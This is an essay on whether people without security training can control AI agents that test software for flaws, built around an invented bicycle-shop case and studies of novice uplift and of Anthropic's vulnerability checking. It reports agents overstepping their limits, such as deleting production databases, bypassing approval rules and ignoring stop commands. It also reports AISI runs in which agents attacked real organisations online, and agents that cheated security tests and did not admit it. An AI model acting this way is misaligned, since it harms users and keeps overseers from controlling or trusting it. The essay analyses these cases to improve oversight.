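# Directing an AI agent whose security work the user cannot evaluate

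## What a user controls when the work is beyond them

Software security testing is the search for flaws that let someone make a program do what its owner forbids. It used to require a trained tester, but AI agents now do much of it, and people with no security training can direct them. Engineers at Anthropic without such training have asked a model in the evening to find a flaw and had a working attack by morning. These users choose the task and receive the result, but cannot judge most of what happens in between. Whether they still control the work depends partly on what there is to check and partly on what control means.

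An invented case illustrates the terms. A woman sells bicycle parts through her own website, which runs on ready-made shop software that a freelancer once modified for her. Customers log in, place orders and look up old ones. She asks an AI agent to test the site for security problems.

Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition in which an agent receives a high-level goal from a person, splits it into sub-tasks, acts through tools, observes the results and revises its plan, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The agent acts far more often than a person checks on it. On the shop's site, this could mean several hundred page requests, filled-in forms and small programs between the owner's one-sentence instruction and the report she reads.

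Suppose the agent reports that a logged-in customer can open a stranger's order by changing a number in the page's address. This is a vulnerability. CERT, which coordinates the handling of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. An exploit is a program or sequence of inputs that uses the vulnerability to produce an effect, here perhaps a script that runs through all the order numbers and saves every name and address. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real, such as opening a single order that belongs to a test account. The difference matters to the site's owner because running the full exploit would copy her customers' data to wherever the agent runs.

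CERT's definition also gives her more say than she might expect, because a vulnerability violates a policy and she sets the policy. She needs no security training to know, for example, that one customer must not see another's order.

### Four questions about the finished work

When the report arrives, the owner might ask:

- Did it work?
- Is the report true?
- Did the agent do only what she asked?
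- What did it change along the way?

She can often find out whether the work succeeded with an outcome check, a test of what the work achieves that she can run without understanding how the agent did it. She opens two accounts, places an order from one and tries to view it from the other. If the order appears, the flaw is real, even if the agent's explanation is muddled. After a repair, she can repeat the test to see whether that particular route is closed. But she can only check flaws the agent found. If the agent reports that the site has no serious flaws, she has nothing to test and can't tell a thorough search from a careless one. Syed and colleagues include in their catalogue of failures an agent that marks a task complete without solving it.

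The whole report is harder to verify because it will contain many claims: how severe the flaw is, what causes it, which parts of the site the agent examined, and perhaps a dozen further findings, some of them false positives (reported vulnerabilities that are not real). The user can check these claims against the agent's log of its own steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that works in three studies of twelve people each, using an agent that operates a web browser. One participant who was ordering food read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart held two. In another task, the agent had to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The agent's most common error was guessing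 a youth price it could not find, which it did six times, and three of the participants noticed.

People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. In the second study, participants who saw a flowchart of the agent's steps recognized wrong answers 39% of the time, against 65% for those who saw a checklist of requirements and assumptions, though the two displays were used for different tasks. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a better display around the checklist. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The studies were small, but most adults could have done the tasks themselves, and participants in the first two studies were already familiar with agents. The shop owner, reading about session handling and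 input validation, is probably less able to spot errors than they were.

To know whether the agent did only what she asked, the shop owner would have to know everything it did, including what it left out of its report. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 695 publicly documented incidents by what went wrong between the AI and the people around it. In 261 of them, the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. These counts cover only reported incidents, so they don't measure how often agents misbehave. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. He could see the charge on his card, but if the shop owner's agent had also tried passwords on her hosting company's login page, she would see no sign of it in the places she normally looks.

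Her last question, what the agent changed, is hard to answer for the same reason, and security testing makes it harder because tests leave behind things such as dummy accounts, uploaded files and altered settings. To list the changes, she would have to know where to look and what was there before. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Claude Cowork to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about fifteen years of family photographs had disappeared. A weakened setting on a web server is harder to notice than missing photographs and can remain for years.

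The user can check whether the exploit worked by testing one condition she can describe in advance. Ruling out side effects is harder because she would have to check every condition she has never thought about.

### The levers that need no expertise

Besides checking the work, the owner can set the agent's goal, limit its access, stop it, accept or reject what it delivers, and pay an expert, all without understanding how an attack works.

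**Setting the goal** can mean more than typing a request. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that supervising an agent step by step defeats the purpose of having one, while periodic review of the overall pattern comes too late for some harms. They want the user to write down beforehand the purposes of the task, the limits of the agent's authority, what it should weigh when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand control back to a human. The shop owner could do a fair amount of this. She could tell the agent to look for ways strangers could reach customer data, touch no real orders, and ask before changing anything. But she cannot write limits against dangers she has never heard of. The agent may also ignore the limits she does write, and Baum and colleagues say a written agenda like this needs some mechanism that makes the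 agent responsive to it. Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database even though he had declared an explicit freeze on changes.

**Limiting access** is more reliable for that reason. If the agent works on a copy of the site filled with invented customers, it cannot leak real customers' data, however it interprets her instructions. A backup that the agent cannot reach also helps, because restoring it undoes changes to the site that she could never have listed, though it cannot retrieve data that has already leaked. But she may set these limits up wrongly. She may not know that the copy still contains the password to the real payment account, or that the agent inherits the permissions of whoever is logged in. Even a company with many people who understand permissions can get this wrong. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated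 permissions while fixing a bug, bypassed a rule that two people must approve live changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Tight limits can also hide problems from the agent, since a copy may lack the misconfiguration that makes the real site vulnerable.

**Stopping** the agent requires a working stop control, enough time to use it and a reason to do so. Wang and colleagues describe cases that lacked one of the first two. A Cursor coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, and an agent built on OpenClaw kept bulk-deleting a user's Gmail inbox despite repeated commands to stop. The particular problem for non-experts is recognizing a reason to stop. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even an engineer may have permission to cancel a change but lack the information to know that they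 should. The shop owner can react to what any customer would notice, such as the site going down. The UK government's guidance *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, last updated in October 2024, includes a similar rule in contracts with human testers, who must agree to stop immediately if they disrupt the service. Such a rule would not catch an agent quietly copying the customer list, because that doesn't disrupt the service.

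**Accepting or rejecting** the agent's work may be the owner's weakest control, although it looks like the most direct. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats human confirmation as a safeguard that can itself fail. It is stronger when the person has independent evidence and the time and authority to challenge the AI, and weaker when the AI's output is the main basis for the decision, as it usually is for the owner. She is then prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, which affects experts and non-experts alike. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one permission request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They note that approving a step properly requires assessing it as an expert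 in the task would, which the owner cannot do. She can still reject anything that fails an outcome check and refuse to act on claims that come without one.

**Paying an expert** is the only option that brings in the knowledge the user lacks. Under the British guidance, government services should use certified testers, and every test report should include a summary that a non-technical reader can follow and enough detail for technical staff to review the findings and decide what to fix first. An expert could rerun the agent's proof of concept, discard the false positives and say which flaw to fix first. The expense may be why the user turned to an agent in the first place. An expert who receives only the final report can test its claims, but can say little about what the agent did elsewhere. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that experts over-rely on AI, especially when the work lies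 slightly outside their own field.

The guidance also requires anyone testing a supplier's software to get the supplier's explicit consent first. The owner can give an agent permission to attack her shop but not her hosting company, and she may not know which systems belong to which.

### What would count as meaningful control

Someone could use all five levers and still wonder whether that amounts to control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a definition that philosophers and engineers have since applied to AI agents. They wrote it for the debate about autonomous weapons but intended it to apply more widely, and they use self-driving cars as another example. The definition has two necessary conditions.

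The first is *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and to the relevant facts around it, so that different reasons would have produced different behaviour. Their example of a system that fails is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave good results by following the wrong property, and a husky in the snow would have fooled it. An agent tracks the shop owner's reasons if it avoids real orders because she wants it to, but not if it avoids them only because it never came across any. After a single clean run, she cannot tell which kind of agent she has.

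The other condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and the possible effects of using it. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for what it does.

The shop owner easily meets (b), because it is her shop and her customers will blame her. She fails (a), because she does not know what the agent can do to the site or the systems connected to it. Tracking is a property of the agent, so it could hold without her knowing. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, and she could not verify it herself.

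Control can still exist despite her failure. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) stresses that the 2018 account suits systems with many people behind them, and that only some of those people need to meet the conditions. An engineer at the company that built the agent might understand its capabilities very well. But the same person has to satisfy both (a) and (b). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In that case, nobody meets the tracing condition. The shop's situation is much the same. The agent's makers know its weaknesses but have never seen her site, while the owner takes responsibility for a tool she believes to be more careful than it is. Mitchell and colleagues observe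 that overseeing agents currently falls almost entirely to users, which makes this split likely.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow people to rely on what others understand. A pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and has a duty to check the aircraft's systems beforehand or have others inspect them. On that reading, an expert who examines the agent and the site before the run, and who accepts some responsibility for the outcome, could supply the understanding the owner lacks. An expert who only reads the report the next morning probably could not. Baum and colleagues are stricter with the user, whom they hold answerable regardless of fault because there was an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Their view settles whom the customers may question, but it does not give the owner the understanding that condition (a) requires.

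Research on *scalable oversight* aims to let a weaker judge supervise an AI that is more capable at the task. For instance, a second AI might criticise the work, or two AIs might debate by arguing for opposing answers before the judge decides. Researchers hope that judging can stay easier than doing the work, so that the owner could assess a finding without learning to test websites. These methods examine claims put to the judge, so they miss any action that no one reports.

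## Novices attacking test systems with chatbots and with agents

Of the shop owner's four questions, "Did it work?" is the easiest to answer, especially in security exercises. In a capture-the-flag contest, the organisers build deliberately weak systems and hide a token in each one, usually a short string of text that nobody should be able to read without breaking in. Submitting the right string solves the challenge. A complete beginner can run this outcome check, and researchers can count successes without assessing how much anyone understood. From September 2025, several groups used such exercises to measure how much AI helps people who know little about hacking. Chatbots helped these novices only a little, but agents did the same kind of work with almost no help from them.

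### Eight hours with a chatbot

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, commissioned RAND, a non-profit research institute, to run a trial of how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers recruited 157 people and randomly gave half of them AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half none. The participants worked on three attack chains, each a series of steps that an attacker has to complete to reach a goal.

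The AI made little measurable difference, and most of the gains in completed chains were small enough to be due to chance. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, despite having eight hours.

That failure also limits what can be learned from the trial about the harder chains, because when almost nobody finishes, counting finishers cannot distinguish a useless assistant from one that gets people halfway. Aguirre and colleagues did find that novices gained most on the first questions in a chain. They call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences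 were not statistically significant either.

*Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) used a finer measure, the number of steps people completed. Its 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight attack tasks, some with code written by AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Those with the code got nearly one step further on average (0.88 steps, 95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). Weaker performers gained most, which fits RAND's hint that AI narrows the gap between novices and technical people. Some of that gain may be regression to the mean, because people who do badly once tend to do better the next time whatever help they get. A separate task-by-task analysis pointed the same way but was not statistically significant.

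A beginner with a 2025 chatbot could get started and perhaps go a little further, but rarely finished anything difficult. One reason was probably that a chatbot only suggests commands, and the person has to run them, read the output and decide what to report back. A beginner who can't tell an important error message from a harmless one may leave out the line that matters. Refusals also slowed people down. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those participants needed three or more further messages to deal with it.

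### The same challenges with an agent

RAND then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs commands and reads the output itself (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, June 2026). The agent used Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models and solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of security, and the person only had to step in occasionally when a process hung.

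The title goes slightly further than the experiment, because RAND's own researchers ran the agent. They contributed little, and infer from this that novices could do the same. The inference seems safe for writing the prompts but less so for the other tasks involved, such as installing the agent or noticing that a process has hung, though neither of these takes any security training. Sperisen and colleagues concede that installation may daunt some people, but point out that a chatbot can help with it.

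It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the person. The trial's participants used models available by August 2025, while the repeat used better models from the following spring, which would probably have helped the participants too.

The test systems also had no defenders watching for an intruder or trying to remove one. Sperisen and colleagues think exercises without active defenders will soon be too easy to measure anything useful. AISI's own exercises have since become too easy in the same way. In December 2026, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

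During the RAND repeat, one agent found a system on which a different model had already made progress, and it saved time and money by building on that progress. A novice would probably have seen only a quick success unless the agent mentioned this in plain words. The token would have been the same, and only someone who knew how long the attack should take would have recognized that the run was unusually short and cheap. The agent's use of a file or login it had not created might have appeared in its log, but a novice would have to know that the file or login did not belong there.

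This spoils a measurement in an exercise, but on the bicycle-parts site it could misdirect the repair. If the first test leaves a working login behind, a second agent could get in through it even after the freelancer has fixed the original flaw. The owner would conclude that the repair had failed, and the freelancer would go back to code that is now sound while the leftover login still worked.

Experts can miss this kind of reuse as well. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security challenge in July 2026. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and included instructions for reusing the accounts and material it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28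 July, when its general security monitoring picked up data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, then spent days going through the records.

AISI had given these agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the incident does not show how often commercial products behave this way. But even the specialists running the test, who had complete logs, learned of the problem from an alarm built for another purpose, and a novice working at home is unlikely to have such an alarm.

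### Students, a chat assistant and twelve agents

A university contest offers a better comparison of people and agents, because both used the same models. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) covers 41 of the 95 people who took part. Most were undergraduates, and 22 of the 41 had little or no knowledge of the subject. The contest lasted 24 hours. Its 17 challenges were newly written, so neither people nor models could have seen the solutions before. The researchers supplied a chat assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude models, and recorded 2,299 messages.

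Before the contest, participants expected to work with the AI step by step. Most said they would refine ideas with it and ask it to confirm their own, and 41% expected to reject some of its suggestions. During the contest, they handed over more and more of the work. Full delegation had a prevalence of 38% in the logs, compared with an average of 16% for refining, confirming and rejecting. Typically, a participant pasted in the whole challenge and added an instruction such as "solve this".

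Participants checked little of what the assistant suggested. Most had said beforehand that they preferred to understand code fully before running it, but the median time between the assistant suggesting a command and the participant returning its output was 23 seconds, including the time to run it. They rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands after reviewing them. The person who wrote the challenges read a sample of the logs and thought that users, even some who rated themselves highly in both AI and security, were serving as an interface between the AI and the computer.

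When the AI failed, the weakest teams often resubmitted the entire challenge with no new information, which Tang and colleagues compare to playing a slot machine. This worked 13% of the time, against a 27% success rate for novice users overall. Comparing these rates is a little unfair to the teams that resubmitted, because the AI had already failed those challenges once, so they were presumably harder. Still, resubmitting didn't help the teams understand why the previous attempt had failed.

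This habit was fairly harmless in the contest because the scoring system rejected every wrong token. If the shop owner asked an agent five times whether her site was safe, she might get five different reports. Without a scoring system to check them, she would probably accept whichever one sounded right.

While the students competed, Tang and colleagues gave the same 17 challenges to twelve autonomous set-ups, combining four agent systems with the three Claude models available in the chat assistant. The best set-up scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points in about four hours of running time, which would have placed it second among the human teams. Its model charges cost $96.32 or $95.32; the paper gives both figures. Two other set-ups would have come third and fifth.

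Some beginners used the chat assistant differently and did well. One participant, User 21, reported no experience in any of the contest's subjects. They kept asking the assistant to explain things, then used the explanations to give it better tasks. User 21 completed several challenges and had the second-highest score among the 12 participants with no experience. They said afterwards that their greatest difficulty was not knowing what questions to ask.

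Novices can learn with an agent too, but it takes longer than an evening. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) follows one computer science student with no hacking experience who used an agent system on contest challenges for almost a year. The agent made it easier to begin by giving her an overview of the work and some structure, but the study also raises concerns about trust and dependency. The student was one of the paper's two authors and had about six years of experience with computer systems, so she had more patience and background than most people who want a website tested.

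### When the person makes the AI worse

The contest suggests that a person directing an AI can make its results worse on attack tasks. The students had access to the same models the agents used, yet the best agent outscored all but one human team. Tang and colleagues conclude that poor prompts and missing context often limited the students more than the models' reasoning did.

Participants with more experience of using AI succeeded in 62% of their tasks, against 27% for those with little. AI errors were also more common in the logs of inexperienced users, at 42% against 17% for experts, and 91% of refusals came from novice AI users. After the contest, many participants blamed the AI for faulty reasoning and code that didn't work, and they trusted it less. But agents using the same models did not have the same problems. Tang and colleagues suspect that many participants did not understand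 what counted as an error or why it had happened. A non-expert may therefore fail and also misjudge whether the tool or the instructions were at fault.

The same thing happens in biology. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the AI models alone often beat the novices using them.

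The contest does not fully isolate the human contribution. The ranking includes teams outside the study, whose use of AI is unknown, and the agents had up to three attempts at each challenge and could use tools directly. Results also depended heavily on the agent system. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best system solved 12 of the 17 challenges and the worst solved 3, so a poor agent system can hold a model back as badly as an unskilled user can. With the weakest model, even the best system solved only 3, which suggests that removing the person helps only if the model can do the work.

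Results from other contests are mixed. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analysed an international student competition in which teams could guide an AI by hand, let an agent work alone or combine the two. Teams using the autonomous or combined approach completed more of the challenges that need repeated testing and tool use, where a chatbot user has to keep carrying results back and forth between the chatbot and the tools.

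In a contest run by the training company Hack The Box, by contrast, agents did not make up for a lack of skill. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on 120 teams that used agents and 958 that did not. Experienced teams gained a good deal from the agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. The teams that used agents may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But it suggests that how well an agent performs still depends on the people who set it up and direct it.

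Experts can improve an agent's results. Tang and colleagues asked the developers of the best agent to retry the five challenges it had failed, this time with a person guiding it. The guided agent solved two, which raised its score to 5,700 and put it in first place. In one of them, the agent had originally tried to open a program with a graphical window on a machine that had no display, and had used up its budget trying to fix the problem. A person experienced in taking programs apart told it to read the program's code instead. Later, they supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and prompted the agent to search the code more widely.

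A non-expert who watched the agent struggle with the same display error for an hour could have seen that it was stuck, but knowing that it could read the code without opening the window takes training. RAND's researchers only had to deal with hung processes, which doesn't require that training.

People without AI could also still win in the summer of 2026. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that AI-assisted teams were faster in Hack The Box's tests, but the top human team solved more challenges. That team included some of the best human hackers, so its result gives a beginner little reason to think that interfering with an agent would help. On the contest evidence, a non-expert who mainly wants the attack to succeed would often do best to give a capable agent the task and leave it alone.

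### The check nobody designed

Leaving the agent to work alone removes an unintended safeguard, and the scoreboards do not measure that loss. A chatbot cannot attack anything until someone runs the commands it suggests, so the person sees each command before it takes effect, and the work stops when they stop. In the RAND trial, having to run the commands themselves kept almost all the novices from completing the harder attacks. It also meant that a chatbot could not change a well-meaning user's site, such as the shop owner's, unless she ran the commands herself.

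Judging by the contest, people used this check badly. Someone who runs a command and returns its output within 23 seconds has not studied it, and someone who rejects fewer than one command in a hundred is barely reviewing them. If that is typical, an agent that runs its own commands removes very little expert judgement, because users applied little when they ran the commands themselves.

A user who hands the work to an agent loses the chance to notice something odd before it happens. Some warning signs can be spotted without security training. If a command contained the name of her hosting company, the shop owner might wonder why a test of her own site was going there. She would have seen that command if a chatbot had given it to her to run, but when an agent runs it, it is one line in a long log that she may never open.

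A novice who uses an agent also loses the slow pace of working by hand, which limits how far a mistaken idea can go. At 23 seconds a command, a person can get through at most about 150 in an hour and has to stay at the keyboard. People also get tired or stuck, and they may lose interest. An agent can pursue a mistaken idea until its budget runs out. In some of the AISI runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution, and it kept looking for other ways through. AISI notes that the prompt does not fully explain the incident, because agents sometimes behaved the same way when the task was solvable as intended.

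An agent leaves a better record than a tired student using a chatbot, and an expert can use that record afterwards. AISI reconstructed its incident by combining automated searches of the logs with expert reading. But a non-expert would need a reason to call an expert and would have to find one, and by then the agent has already acted.

An agent could instead ask permission before each step, which would restore the pause but probably not much judgement. When the contest assistant proposed next steps, participants approved them or carried them out after a median of 14 seconds. The approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe would make this worse as requests pile up. Asking only before unusual steps might work better, but someone has to decide in advance which steps are unusual, and the non-expert is poorly equipped to do that.

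With chatbots, the user's lack of skill limited the attack, and their presence provided a weak, accidental form of control. A capable agent running unattended removes both the limit and the control, so the user gets a much better result but has fewer chances to see how the agent got it.

### What the token leaves out

All of these exercises rely on a check that the organisers prepared, knowing that a weakness exists and what the right token is. A beginner without the token knows the work is unfinished. The shop owner has no such signal when her agent reports that it found nothing.

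The user also can't tell much from the token about how the agent got it. CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, found agents that passed security tests by looking up the token online, or by overwhelming a server when the test required them to exploit a particular vulnerability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes tried forbidden methods, and that the models did not reliably admit this when asked.

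The method of attack may not matter to a contestant who only wants points, but it matters a great deal to the shop owner. If her agent floods her site with requests until it goes offline, she loses a day's sales and learns that a flood can take the site down, but not whether one customer can read another's orders.

The organisers of the student competition that Xi and colleagues analysed tried to solve this problem by requiring teams to hand in their conversations with the AI or the agent's full record. They checked whether the token followed from the recorded steps and gave no credit for an unexplained jump to the right answer. This is a sensible rule for a contest, but it depends on judges who can follow an attack from its log, and the users who most need that check cannot do it themselves.

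So the exercises answer only the first of the shop owner's four questions. A token does not show that the agent's explanation is true, that the agent kept to the task or that it left the system as it found it. The RAND repeat is good evidence that an agent can break into a passive test system for a person who contributes almost nothing, but not that the person controlled the break-in. Real software has no hidden token, although some outcomes are nearly as easy to check. Engineers with no security training found this when an agent gave them a working exploit.

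Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes more than 1,000 agent sessions that the research group OALABS recovered from a compromised server. The attacker often gave only vague instructions, and the agent found the weaknesses, wrote the exploits and collected the data. He breached at least 14 companies, but the logs contain no evidence that he made money from it.

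He ran his agents on someone else's server. When the owner discovered the intrusion, they copied his whole working directory, including his instructions and the agents' complete logs, and gave it to the researchers. The logs also contained his full name, his location and where he had studied, because he had once asked Claude for help with his CV. The case came to light because of these mistakes, and more careful attackers may have left nothing for researchers to find. This attacker could break into one company after another, but he didn't realise that his agents were recording everything he did.

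## Engineers without security training who received working exploits

In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release because it was so good at attacking software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions engineers at the company with no formal security training who asked the model in the evening to find a flaw that would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine over a network. By the next morning, they had a complete, working exploit.

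Carlini and colleagues do not say how many engineers did this or what software they attacked. The engineers could presumably set up a test machine, read an error message and ask a colleague in security for help, none of which the owner of the bicycle-parts shop can do. But like her, they had no training to help them judge what the agent had made.

### What the engineers could tell by morning

An engineer can check an exploit of this kind by running it. They can start the vulnerable program on a spare machine and run the exploit from another. If the first machine carries out the exploit's commands, the flaw is real.

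The specialists also checked exploits by running them. Carlini and colleagues spent several days verifying and writing up two exploits for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and still expected to have made mistakes because they are not kernel developers. They were very confident that the exploits worked, since running one gave them full control of the machine, but less confident that they understood them. An untrained engineer would have equally good reason to believe that an exploit works, but would understand much less about why it does.

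The engineers would have learned far less if the agent had produced no exploit overnight. Anthropic ran its agent about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for under $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw it found was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have picked that run in advance. Someone who paid for a single run would probably have found nothing and might have concluded that the system was safe.

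### How Anthropic checked its findings

The security researchers had thousands of findings to sort, so they used a chain of checks. It starts with a container, an environment that holds the program and its source code and has no connection to the internet or other systems. The container limits the damage the agent can do, but it doesn't help verify findings.

Inside the container, the agent receives an instruction that amounts to "find a security vulnerability". It reads the code for possible vulnerabilities and runs the program to test them, repeating this as needed. It then either reports that it found nothing or submits a bug report with a proof of concept and the steps to reproduce the bug.

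Running the program filters out many ideas that seem plausible. *When Mythos Owns The Loop* (2026) describes how the security company Netskope used the same model on its own products. The model flagged more than 40 possible memory errors in two Windows drivers, but only nine findings passed Netskope's test, which required crashing the running driver three times from a clean start.

For memory errors, the best check is a tool called AddressSanitizer. Programs written in languages such as C and C++ can read or write outside the memory they have reserved, sometimes with no visible effect. AddressSanitizer checks the program's memory accesses and stops the program with an error report when one goes out of bounds. A user can see that the program has stopped without understanding the flaw. An AI model can write a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist, but the description won't make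 the program crash. When Anthropic sent the makers of Firefox 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all of them turned out to be real.

Someone needs to check that the right program crashed, because the fault could be in test code the agent wrote. For open-source software, Netskope counts a crash only if it occurs in the original project's code. A fresh copy of the model receives the input that causes the crash and a script for building the test, but none of the first copy's reasoning. It downloads the current version of the software, builds it in a separate environment and repeats the test. A non-expert who cannot set this up could still ask the agent for a package that someone else can run.

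Next, Anthropic gives the bug report to another instance of Mythos Preview and asks whether the bug is "real and interesting", to filter out bugs that exist but would affect hardly anyone. Unlike a crash, the answer is a judgement, and a second instance of the same model may repeat the first one's mistakes.

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, tested Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories and made its reviewer more independent. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the reviewing agent uses a different model and prompt, tries to disprove each finding, and cannot report findings of its own. It catches many false findings that the first agent would miss when checking its own work. Netskope uses three reviewers, each with a different reason to doubt the finding. One searches public records and discovered that nine supposedly new bugs were already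 known.

If an agent's report describes a flaw as confirmed, the user needs to know what the agent did to confirm it. In daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who develops the data-transfer program curl, describes a report that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team spent several hours on them and was left with one.

In the last check of Anthropic's process, people at outside security firms reproduce each finding they receive, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write a report for the people who maintain the software.

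### How far the experts agreed with the model

By April, the experts had reviewed 198 reports by hand. Carlini and colleagues found that the experts gave the same severity rating (low, medium, high or critical) as Claude for 89% of them, and a rating within one level for 98%. By 2 November 2026, the corresponding figures on Anthropic's public dashboard were 88.0% and 97.9%, based on 1,868 findings.

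The agent's ratings are much less reliable at the top of the scale, which a non-expert might not realize. Claude rated 302 of the findings as critical, and the firms agreed with 170 of those ratings, or 56%. They lowered 110 to high and 22 to medium or low. The overall agreement is strong mainly because Claude rated most findings as high, and the firms agreed with 1,079 of those 1,128 ratings. The firms changed critical ratings most often, and those are the ratings most likely to make the shop owner panic or pay for an urgent repair.

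The sample probably also makes the model look better than it is, because it covers only findings in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, and Anthropic prioritizes severe flaws when reporting. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in May, gives a broader count of 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. Reviewers confirmed 90.6% of them as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. The equivalent share in the November comparison is 96%.

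Maintainers gave lower ratings still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity levels, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. Anthropic explains that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude does not have. Severity also depends on how people use the software, which the shop owner may know more about than the agent. For example, she may know that she never switched on the feature that contains the flaw.

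Garrity also questions how many of the findings are real, because the ledger then held more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This is weaker evidence, since fixes take time and, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company may withdraw an entry just because someone edited it. But Anthropic defines true findings broadly, including duplicates and bugs that maintainers decide not to fix, so a report can count as true even if it is useless to the maintainer.

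Claude has produced findings faster than experts have reviewed them. Carlini and colleagues warned in April that Anthropic might eventually have to relax expert review, and promised to announce any change beforehand. By 2 November, Claude had produced 37,966 candidate findings, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, including 3,225 without the independent check, some of them at the maintainers' request. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says only that each report "generally" reflects a finding that a human researcher has confirmed.

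In October, Anthropic also launched a free scanning service for open-source projects that choose to join. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human capacity to validate findings as the bottleneck. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) lists the service's findings among those that no human has reviewed. Anthropic works with six outside firms and still doesn't have enough experts, so the shop owner is unlikely to find one to check every item in her agent's report.

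### Flaws that cause no crash

Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because they are easy to verify. Mythos Preview also found many logic flaws, in which the program runs as written but allows something its owner forbids. Some let people log in without a password or make themselves administrators. AddressSanitizer can't detect these flaws because they involve no invalid memory access, so Carlini and colleagues say they lose their near-perfect way to validate findings.

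The flaw that lets one customer of the bicycle-parts shop open another's order is of this kind. The tool cannot recognize it, but the owner can, because she knows the rule that the software breaks. She needs only her two test accounts to check for it.

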